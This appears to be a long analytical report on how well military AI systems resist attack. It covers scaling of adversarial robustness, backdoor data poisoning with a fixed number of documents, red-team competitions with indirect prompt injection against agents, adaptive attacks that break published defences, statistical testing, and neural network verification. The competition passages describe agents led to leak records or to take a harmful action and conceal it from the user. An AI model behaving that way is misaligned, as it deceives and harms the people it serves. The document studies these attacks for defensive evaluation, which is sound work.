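K is the computing the attacker spends, and c and a depend on the model and the task. As an illustration, suppose a red team succeeds 1 percent of the time and the opponent has 100 times as much computing. If a is 0.5, the odds rise tenfold and the opponent succeeds about 9 percent of the time. If a is 0.3, the opponent succeeds only about 4 percent of the time. The exponent a was often smaller for larger models, which is an advantage against an opponent with far more computing. A success rate measured at one level of computing doesn't show how the model would fare against a state, but a red team could estimate a for its own model by repeating an attack at several levels.

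Whether larger models are harder to break also depends on how researchers measure the attacker's effort. Larger Pythia models took more steps to break than smaller ones. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps, so attacking a larger one took more computing power mainly because each step did. That would barely hinder an opponent with plenty of computing power.

### The race between attack and defence

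Few companies release a model without some training against attacks, so Howe and colleagues added adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the model, adds the altered texts to the training data with their correct labels, and repeats the process. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent. On the spam task, adversarial training with a hundred-thousandth of the computing used to train the original model cut one attack's success rate from 50 percent to under 10 percent.

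The attacker can respond by searching for longer. Let D be the computing that the defender spends on adversarial training, and A what the attacker must then spend on each text to succeed 2 percent of the time. On the spam task the relationship was roughly

A = k × Dˢ

with s below 1 at every size. If s were 0.5, for instance, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. If both sides kept doubling their computing, the attacker would succeed more and more often.

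But the factor k grew with model size, so the attacker's advantage shrank. Howe and colleagues conclude that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues beyond the sizes they studied. The comparison also leaves out a benefit to the defender, since adversarial training protects every text, while this attacker has to search again for each new one. That benefit matters if an opponent needs to corrupt thousands of reports, but much less if corrupting one report about a bridge is enough.

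The protection didn't always carry over to new attacks. After training against tokens at the end of a text, larger models resisted tokens placed a little before the end fairly well, and better than small models did. No size of model reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning. Size helped a model generalise from a known attack to a close variant, but an opponent can use a less similar attack.

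Howe and colleagues studied mostly classifiers and only one kind of defence, whereas companies normally combine several. The models on Fury's vehicles are within the range of sizes the study tested, but the model that plans Fury's missions is much larger than any in the study.

### A formula for vision models

The evidence for size looks stronger in vision, which is what a drone mainly depends on to find a truck. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers with between 20 million and 2.92 billion parameters. They disturbed the images in six ways and took the average success rate over all six. The best-fitting line was

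attack success in percent = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(parameters)

A model with one billion (10⁹) parameters should have a rate of 141.18 − 13.39 × 9, or about 21 percent. Each tenfold increase in size lowers the rate by another 13.4 percentage points. The line gives about 7 percent at 10 billion parameters and reaches zero near 35 billion. At 100 billion it gives minus 6 percent, which is impossible.

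A straight line has no floor at zero, so this one must fail somewhere. A curve that flattened out could fit the same models nearly as well and would imply a very different rate at 100 billion. There are signs of flattening in the data. Six of the models show how well the line does:

| Model | Parameters | Rate from the formula | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 23 million | 43% | 33% |
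| DINOv2-B | 87 million | 35% | 22% |
| DINOv2-L | 306 million | 28% | 13% |
| DINOv2-G | 1.14 billion | 20% | 10% |
| SwinV2-L | 198 million | 30% | 17% |
| PaliGemma | 2.92 billion | 14% | 32% |

The four DINOv2 models are the fairest comparison, because they belong to one family and were trained on the same 142 million images. Size clearly helped, but the benefit shrank as the models grew. The rate fell by about 18 points per tenfold increase in parameters from the smallest model to DINOv2-L, and by only about 4 from there to the largest. Zimmerli and colleagues also cite earlier work with optimised attacks on small images, in which robustness grew with size and then levelled off near 90 percent.

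PaliGemma is the largest of the 36 models, and its measured rate is more than twice what the formula gives. SwinV2-L has a fifteenth as many parameters and about half the rate. PaliGemma may have been at a disadvantage because it wasn't designed for this task. The researchers trained only an added final layer. Even if that explains the result, it would still matter to an armed force, which will often adapt a general-purpose model in a similar way.

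Larger models also tend to have more training data, so some of the apparent effect of size could come from the data. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a second formula that included both size and data, and size still accounted for most of the improvement, at 12.5 points per tenfold increase. The formula can't control for differences in design or image quality, which they consider more important than scale.

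### Average disturbances and chosen ones

The vision formula is based on disturbances that were made without searching for the model's weak points. They included random shifts in colour and brightness, geometric masks laid over the picture, objects moved onto new backgrounds, noise, blur, simulated weather, and paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of familiar objects. These are useful tests for a drone that has to work in fog or see past a net, but they are much weaker evidence of how a model would handle an opponent who designs a pattern specifically for it. Zimmerli and colleagues leave attacks of that kind to future work.

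The toy detector showed how much the effects of random noise and chosen changes can differ. An opponent of the real models could pick an existing mask from the collection without designing anything. CLIP-ViT-H-14, a classifier with 986 million parameters, had an average rate of about 23 percent, but its rate against the worst single mask was 87 percent. The same few masks tended to do the most damage across a family of models, so an opponent who knew only the family could choose an effective mask in advance.

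Six volunteers sorting images into ten classes got 93 percent right under the heaviest version of the mask. ResNet50, a model with only 26 million parameters, got 26 percent. After training on images with a similar mask, it got 87 percent, slightly better than a DINOv2 model more than three times its size. It then coped with new mask shapes and rotations but had more trouble with new colours. Training may therefore have helped this small model more than extra parameters would have, but the model shared the language models' weakness when the attack changed.

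### Poisoned training data

Larger models could be easier for an opponent to attack through their training data. Developers train them on more text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, perhaps 0.1 percent. At that share, poisoning a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens would take about 155,000 documents of ordinary length.

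The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption together. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and repeated each combination three times.

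The planted backdoor was a harmless one that was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document contained the phrase followed by gibberish. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

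A constant number of documents also makes the attack harder to find in a larger model. Suppose inspectors read 100,000 training documents at random, recognise any poisoned one, and all documents are about as long as the poisoned ones:

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Poisoned share with 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
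| Poisoned documents | 1 in about 29,000 | 1 in about 620,000 |
| Chance that the inspectors find at least one | 97% | 15% |

The attacker does the same work in both cases, but the inspectors' chance of noticing falls from near certainty to about one in seven. Testing the finished model isn't much easier if they don't know the trigger. Trying all 125 trillion possible three-token triggers would take about 4,000 years at a thousand prompts a second. Inspectors have better methods, such as automatic filters for suspicious documents, but to build a filter they have to know roughly what to look for.

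Armed forces that adapt a commercial model also have to check their own data for poisoning. Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a developer adjusts a finished model with a much smaller set of examples. They taught an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

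### How far the poisoning result reaches

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents can compromise "an LLM of any size", as ExecutiveGov reports when it connects the experiment to the commercial language models that the Pentagon offers on its GenAI.mil platform. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than secretly sending out data, so the result also doesn't prove that 250 documents could plant a complex policy in a leading model. It does make poisoning a more plausible threat to such models, because the large volume of clean text that people had relied on to prevent it didn't do so at any model size in the study.

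Developers also train a model in several further stages before releasing it, partly to make it refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive this training. In a related experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

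*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports attack success after each training stage for models with up to 4 billion parameters. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. After this first stage, the attack worked in 0.2 percent of cases, counting a case as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. The rate rose to 22.5 percent after the next stage and was 20 percent at the end. Testing after the first stage would therefore have revealed almost nothing, and later training made the backdoor more effective. But this was a single run on a fairly small model, and 0.1 percent is far more poisoned text than 250 documents.

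No settled theory predicts how data poisoning affects models larger than those tested. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) notes that an earlier formula for the effect of poisoned data had no theoretical explanation for its exponent, and proposes exponents that vary with the regime. If it is right, a number that stays constant between 600 million and 13 billion parameters might not stay constant at a trillion.

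### An experiment that could settle the question

Comparing products from different companies can't show whether today's larger leading models are harder to break or only harder to check, because the products also differ in data, safety training and outside filters. Public attack competitions can't isolate the effect of size for the same reason. The best evidence would come from one developer training the same design at several sizes, such as 10 billion, 100 billion and a trillion parameters, with the same data mix and safety training.

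Red teams would then attack each model on the same military task, such as answering questions from a brigade's files. They would have equal budgets and be free to change their methods, and some would use kinds of attack the developer hadn't trained the model against. For each model size, the researchers would record how many attempts and how much computing it took to reach a given success rate. If the number of attempts rose with size, larger models would be harder to break. If only the computing rose, in step with what each model needs to run, most of the apparent protection would come from the expense of running larger models.

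A second part of the experiment would measure how hard the models are to check. The developer would plant a backdoor in some copies of each model that causes a harmless stand-in for a military failure, such as leaving one marked unit out of a summary. All the copies would have to go through the usual stages of training before inspection. Inspectors who didn't know which copies had backdoors would then get the same number of hours for each model size. The share of backdoors they found, and the number of clean copies they wrongly accused, would show whether larger models are harder to check and by how much.

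The main obstacle is the cost of computing. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. With 20 tokens per parameter, as in the poisoning study, a model with a trillion parameters needs nearly 6,000 times as much computing as one with 13 billion. No one will train dozens of models that size from scratch for a test. Souly and colleagues needed less computing for their German-language backdoor because they started from a half-trained model and added poisoned text over a short stretch of further training. A developer could do the same with saved copies of a large model, although poison added late may have different effects from poison present throughout training.

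Only the companies that build the largest models have such copies. They have little commercial reason to publish a result showing that the largest model is the easiest to break, so a military buyer would probably have to require the experiment in the contract.

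## How much a passed test proves

Buyers will seldom get results from an experiment like that, and are more likely to get a report that a model completed some number of trials without a failure. Testers can calculate how much such a result proves if the trials are a random sample of the situations in which soldiers will use the model, but the calculation is not valid when an opponent picks those situations.

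### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a drone makes *n* test flights and never leaves its permitted area. Let *p* be the chance that it leaves the area on any one flight, and assume that this chance is the same for every flight and doesn't depend on earlier ones. The probability of *n* clean flights is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Testers look for the value of *p* at which its probability has fallen to 5 percent, and they reject all higher values. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

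p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 200 clean flights, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the drone leaves its area on fewer than 1.5 percent of flights. This means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 campaigns of 200 flights would be clean.

| Failure rate that testers want to rule out | Clean trials needed |
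|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 5,000 (the bystander check) | 14,978 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 from 2,995 to about 4,740. Testers also risk rejecting good equipment. A drone that fails on average once in 2,000 flights has half the allowed failure rate, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 flights without a failure.

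### Two papers from 1993

Engineers met this problem long before large models, when software began to control aircraft. Airliners are usually required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, since it still leaves about a one in ten chance that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will suffer such a failure within 30 years. They add that military systems often have looser safety requirements, because the advanced technology needed for protection from the enemy conflicts with the simple designs needed for protection from the system's own faults.

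The same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli asked in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* whether statistical methods could establish such a low rate. They considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, which is ten times as strict as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

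Butler and Finelli then considered debugging. Each repair lowers a program's failure rate, and a reliability growth model predicts the rate after further repairs from the pattern so far. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement. But the last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time needed to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

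Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, its testers had run it for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, that estimate had risen, and they had run the system for about 70 times the new figure. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so after each repair testers have to rebuild some of their confidence in the system.

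Butler and Finelli show that test time can become manageable if a system receives few inputs in service and testers can run it much faster than real time. A language model at a headquarters may fit this description, but someone also has to decide whether each answer is right. To have 95 percent confidence that a model misreads fewer than one page in a million, a force would need to see it read three million pages without an error. At the rate officials give for Maven, the software would process that many pages in half a day. A person who spent one minute checking each page would need about 25 working years.

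### What prior knowledge can add

Testers seldom start out knowing nothing about a system, and Bayesian statistics allows them to combine earlier knowledge with test results. Suppose engineers believe that the monitor on the drone probably fails only once in 10,000 flights. They allow a 10 percent chance of a flaw that would make it fail once in 100. After 300 clean flights, the probability of the flaw is

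0.1 × 0.99³⁰⁰ / (0.1 × 0.99³⁰⁰ + 0.9 × 0.9999³⁰⁰) ≈ 0.6 percent

Without the earlier knowledge, 300 clean flights would show only that the monitor fails less than once in 100 flights. That knowledge supports a stronger conclusion, but the conclusion depends heavily on what the engineers assumed. If the possible flaw causes a failure once in 1,000 flights, the probability that it exists is still about 8 percent after 300 clean flights. That is close to the engineers' estimate before the tests, so nearly all their confidence comes from what they already believed.

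Engineers can justify such a belief about the monitor, whose program they fully understand, but they have much less basis for it with a large model. A bridge that holds a 40-tonne truck will also hold a 30-tonne one, so a single test covers every lighter load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software lacks this continuity because its failures come from particular combinations of events, which may lie between two combinations that passed testing.

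Someone with no prior opinion might treat every value of *p* as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, this person should see only about a 50 percent chance that the next *n* will all be clean too. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining tests with other evidence can let engineers justify higher reliability, but not as high as the most critical systems require.

### When an opponent chooses the inputs

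A failure rate is an average over the inputs a model receives:

p = q₁ × f₁ + q₂ × f₂ + q₃ × f₃ + …

Here *q* is how often each input arises, and *f* is the chance that the model fails on it. Suppose a model always misreads reports in one unusual format, which accounts for one report in 10,000. Its failure rate is then 0.0001, and it has a 74 percent chance of getting through 2,995 random reports without an error. An opponent who knows about the format can use it for every false report, and the model will fail on all of them. The opponent has changed only *q*, but the testers' bound on *p* no longer holds because it assumed the original *q*.

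An opponent who doesn't know the weakness can search for it. If each attempt has an independent chance of one in 1,000, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − 0.999ᵏ

If a model fails on average once in 1,000 independent attempts, an opponent has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one failure in 1,000 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 2,995. Testers need the same number of trials, 2,995 without a failure, to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence.

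Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failure, so their later attempts tend to be better. They also try many versions of one idea, which all fail together if the idea is bad. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a prompt that fails once may work the next time. If one prompt in 1,000 always works and the rest never do, repeating a randomly chosen prompt is almost always useless. But if every prompt has a one in 1,000 chance of working on each try, repeating any of them 1,000 times gives a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

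Repeating a request many times can draw out harmful answers that a single try misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. They first took one answer to each request, choosing the likeliest word at every step, and then drew 10,000 random answers. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6 to 74 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and from 1.0 to 27 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4. A Qwen model also started at 1.6 percent but rose to 64 percent, a difference from Llama that the single answers did not show.

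An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and at this scale even a very good judge can distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, independently each time, it would report a harmful answer for 63 percent of requests even if every answer the model gave was safe. Still, the large differences between the models suggest that the judge's errors don't explain the whole increase.

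### Five success rates from one competition

A much larger set of attacks comes from a competition that the company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models, and that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The agents used simulated tools in 44 scenarios. In one, an agent worked as a medical clerk with orders never to show a patient's records to anyone else, and attackers tried to make it reveal them.

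The competition produced several success rates:

| What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|
| An attempt that works | About 3.4% of attempts |
| A session with an agent in which the attack works | 12.7% of sessions |
| A forbidden behaviour that someone triggers at least once | 100% for every model |
| A forbidden behaviour that one query from a curated set triggers | 20% to 60%, depending on the model |
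| A forbidden behaviour that ten such queries trigger | Near 100% for most models |

The rate per session is higher than the rate per attempt because attackers can make several attempts in a session. A defence would have counted as broken after one success in thousands of attempts, so the 100 percent figure shows only that no one's defences stopped every attack during a month in which a crowd competed for $171,800 in prizes.

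The curated set contains 4,700 attacks that had already worked in the competition. Zou and colleagues used them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. At a success rate of 3.4 percent per attempt, ten independent attempts would trigger a given behaviour about 30 percent of the time, whereas ten queries from the curated set nearly always did. Much of the difference comes from the work competitors had put into finding those attacks. The rate per attempt is a better guide to an opponent starting from nothing, and the curated rates to one who already has a collection of proven attacks.

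Attackers also succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions when they hid instructions in material the agent had to read, compared with 5.7 percent when they addressed the agent directly. The brigade's question-answering system is exposed to the same kind of attack.

### Hidden instructions against 13 models

The next competition covered only such hidden instructions. To win, an attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and then give the user an answer that concealed it. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controls the text of one marketing message and wants the assistant to mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

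The organisers prepared 41 such scenarios and used 37 for the final results. In most of them, a program checked whether the action had taken place, and a language model judged whether the agent's answer hid it. After the organisers removed duplicates, 464 participants had made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2 percent. The rates differed widely between models:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Attempts per success |
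|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 77 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 12 |

More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. Attack success rates had a correlation of −0.31 with scores on a test of difficult science questions, and with 13 models a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 30 percent of the time. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored around 85 percent on the science test, but attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its general ability, which fits the mixed evidence on model size.

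The results also show that real attempts are far from independent. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, attackers would have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios. They succeeded in 13. Uneven effort across scenarios may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others.

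The attackers' skill and their reuse of attacks also mattered. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Many successful attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model.

Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked against the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, but attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked against Opus. A tester who collects attacks that beat weak models could therefore pass a strong model without trying anything likely to break it.

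These percentages don't translate directly into risk in the field. Attackers saw the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their filters. Those conditions make attacks easier than usual. But the attackers could place text in only one source and had only one turn, so the competition doesn't show what an opponent could achieve by influencing an agent over several days.

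### Defences that passed their first tests

Developers often test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere re-examined 12 published defences. Attackers' reported success rates against most of these had been near zero. By adapting their attacks to each defence, the researchers succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

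Attacks succeeded far more often once they were adapted. The defence MetaSecAlign let through 2 percent of a fixed set of attacks, but 96 percent of the adapted ones. For Spotlighting, another defence, the rate rose from as low as 1 percent to above 95 percent. PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters, still let through 71 percent of the adapted attacks.

People found weaknesses that automated search missed. In a selected group of scenarios, the search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while participants in an online contest collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the people somewhat, since more than 500 took part and only one had to succeed in each scenario. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

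The researchers gave their attackers ample computing power and chose not to measure how hard each defence was to break. Their results therefore don't distinguish a defence that falls in a minute from one that falls after a day. They accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. Their experiments refute the original claims of near-zero risk, but don't show whether a defence would delay an opponent long enough to be useful.

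### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from a test with no failures if they measure how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test question will produce a harmful answer, even if the model hasn't yet given one. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions.

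Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by the same proportion with every tenfold increase:

| Questions | Exponent | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
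| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test set. In tests of whether a model would give out information on dangerous substances, they used 900 questions to forecast the greatest risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of cases. A forecast of one in 1,000 could mean a true value anywhere from one in 100 to one in 10,000, which is rough but much more informative than a report of no failures.

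The probabilities themselves may be too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues solve this by making an unsafe copy of the model, which gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from the copy and give each one a weight equal to its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the copy. For example, suppose 400 of 1,000 answers from the copy are harmful, and each is 4,000 times less likely in the original. The estimated risk is

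(400 / 4,000) / 1,000 = 1 in 10,000

Researchers used this method to estimate risks of about one in 10,000 from only 500 samples. A military buyer would need the model's parameters or the vendor's help to do the same.

Both methods depend on the choice of questions. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intention of attacking the model, could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues assume that questions asked in service come from the same source as the test questions and that attackers don't adapt. Their forecasts therefore suit a headquarters that wants to know how often ordinary use will go wrong. They would not have predicted the results of *The Attacker Moves Second*, where attackers changed the questions until they found ones that worked.

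### Reporting what an attack costs

If a determined attacker can usually succeed in the end, a verdict of pass or fail tells a commander little. Testers could instead report how much time, money, skill and access an attacker needed. DARPA's score for its SABER exercises includes time and cost, but it merges them with the damage into one number. For the brigade's system, a more useful report might look like this:

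| What the red team had | Work before the first false answer about the bridge | Work for each further false answer |
|---|---|---|
| No view of the answers | No success in 200 hours | Unknown |
| A view of the answers | 30 hours | 20 minutes |
| A stolen copy of the model | 4 hours | 20 minutes |

The brigade would learn from these invented figures to keep its answers secret and to assume the worst if it loses a copy of the model. It could also judge a new filter by how much work the filter adds for an attacker. A filter that raised the 4 hours to 40 might be worth buying even if the red team still got through.

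The cost of repeating an attack should have its own column. If an attack costs $50,000 to find and $50 to use, a single use costs $50,050, but 1,000 uses average $100 each. The 2026 competition suggests that attacks can be very cheap when many people look for them. Its prizes totaled $40,000, less than $5 per success, excluding the participants' time and the cost of running the models.

Measured costs have a limit of their own. If a red team breaks a system in 30 hours, the cheapest attack takes at most 30 hours, and a better team might need two. A red team that fails provides no such ceiling. Testers can still use the zero-failure formula here if they count whole teams instead of attempts, because the attempts of one team depend on one another. Suppose ten teams, drawn at random from those an opponent could hire, all fail within a budget of $500,000. Then

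1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26 percent

so testers can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 26 percent of such teams would succeed on that budget. To get this below 5 percent, they would need 59 teams to fail. No armed force is likely to hire 59 red teams for one model, and the opponent's team may be better than any of those in the sample.

### What would settle the dispute

Supporters of red teaming and sceptics such as Khlaaf and Myers West disagree about whether one group of attackers' failures are good evidence of what the next group will achieve. Armed forces could test this. Before a system enters service, its red team would record a forecast, for example that nobody who can see the answers will corrupt the bridge report in less than 30 hours. New teams would then attack the same version of the system, with a larger budget, full knowledge of the earlier attacks and a prize for proving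 the forecast wrong.

The exercise would have to cover many systems, since a single forecast could be right by luck. If new teams regularly succeeded in a tenth of the forecast time, the sceptics would be right that a red team's report is a poor basis for trusting a system. If the forecasts held for 20 systems out of 20, testers could claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 14 percent of such forecasts are wrong. That assurance would fall far short of the standards for airliners, but it would give commanders a measured error rate for red-team reports, which they now lack.

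Dziemian and colleagues intend to repeat their competition regularly with new scenarios and current models. Before each round, the organisers could publish a forecast of how many attempts participants will need to break each model.

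## Whether proof can reach billion-parameter models

Even after a long run of failed attacks, the next one may succeed. A mathematical proof can rule this out for a stated set of inputs, because it covers every input in the set, including those no tester or attacker has tried. Engineers can already prove useful statements about small neural networks, but not yet about models with billions of parameters, and the statements they do prove often have little to do with battlefield conditions.

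### What a proof covers

A proof about a neural network has the form

for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) satisfies the condition C

For the truck detector, X might contain every image that differs from one photograph by at most one brightness step per pixel, and C might be that the detector outputs "truck". Proofs of this kind give a lower limit on the robustness R, while attacks give an upper limit. If attackers find a damaging change for 20 of 100 images, and engineers prove that none exists for 70 others, R lies between 0.70 and 0.80.

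The simplest way to look for such a proof is with interval bounds. A program works out the smallest and largest value that each number in the network can take. For example, a tiny network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons, a and b. Each neuron computes a sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative:

a = max(0, 2x)

b = max(0, 2x − 1)

score = a − b + 0.5

The network answers "truck" if the score is above zero. The program finds that a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1. The lowest score these bounds allow is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the program cannot prove that the answer is always "truck". But a is 0 only when x is 0, and b is 1 only when x is 1, so a and b cannot take these values together. The true minimum is 0.5. The program's bound is too low because it kept only the range of each neuron and did not track that both depend on the same x.

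In a deep network, the error grows because each layer starts from bounds that are already too wide. If every layer doubled the excess width, ten layers would multiply it by about 1,000. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that these methods can make "stupid mistakes" for this reason, although they work well in practice. Such mistakes may keep a correctly written verifier from proving a true statement, but they never make it prove a false one.

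Better programs keep formulas as well as ranges. In the example, b is never greater than x when x is between 0 and 1. The score is therefore at least 2x − x + 0.5, or x + 0.5. This is never below 0.5, which proves the statement.

### Why the number of cases explodes

When the bounds are still too loose, the program can split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. Here it can split on neuron b, which is undecided because 2x − 1 can be positive or negative. If x is at most 0.5, b is 0 and the score is at least 0.5. If x is at least 0.5, a is at least 1 and b is at most 1, so the score is again at least 0.5. Simple interval bounds are enough to prove each case.

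Each additional undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so n undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Twenty can produce about a million, and 300 can produce about 10⁹⁰. Good programs settle large groups of cases at once, but no known method avoids this exponential growth for every network.

A benchmark from an annual contest between verification programs shows why. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark's designer turned logic puzzles with up to 100 yes-or-no variables into small networks. Each network produces a forbidden output for some input exactly when its puzzle has a solution. A program that could quickly verify every network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, which computer scientists have been trying to do for more than 50 years. Several programs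 solved all 100 puzzles in the contest, so the worst case doesn't always arise.

Another benchmark rewrites a network so that it gives the same answers but has more undecided neurons, which makes it harder to verify. Parameter count is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty. But larger networks generally have more neurons, and a larger set X leaves more of them undecided.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, add a further difficulty. Their attention layers decide how much weight to give each part of the input. They do this with a function called softmax, which for two scores s and t gives the first part a weight of

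eˢ / (eˢ + eᵗ)

If softmax turns two scores between −1 and 1 into attention weights, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. A program that bounds the top and bottom of the softmax fraction separately gets an upper limit of 3.7, although no weight can exceed 1. Attention layers also multiply numbers that both depend on the input. Once a program fixes whether a simple neuron is on or off, the neuron's formula is a straight line. Exponentials and products stay curved however often the program splits their range, so splitting reduces the error but never removes it. Researchers are still working on tighter limits for softmax, for example in *Vertex-Softmax* (2026).

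### What the verification programs can do

Researchers have held the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year since 2020. Entrants receive a network, a property and a time limit. Their program must either prove the property or find a counterexample, which is an input that violates it. Programs gain 10 points for a right answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. In 2025, eight teams submitted programs, which ran on 16 main benchmarks and nine additional ones, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 programs, 24 main benchmarks and six additional ones. The rules in both years allowed six hours in total for each benchmark, except for two in 2026 that had more.

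The winner in both years was α,β-CROWN, a program from a team led by the University of Illinois. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. A high share of solved problems therefore doesn't mean that the networks were safe. Results on five benchmarks show how much the problems vary:

| Network's task | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Best result |
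|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 solved |
| Classifying small photos with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 of 200; next best 123 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
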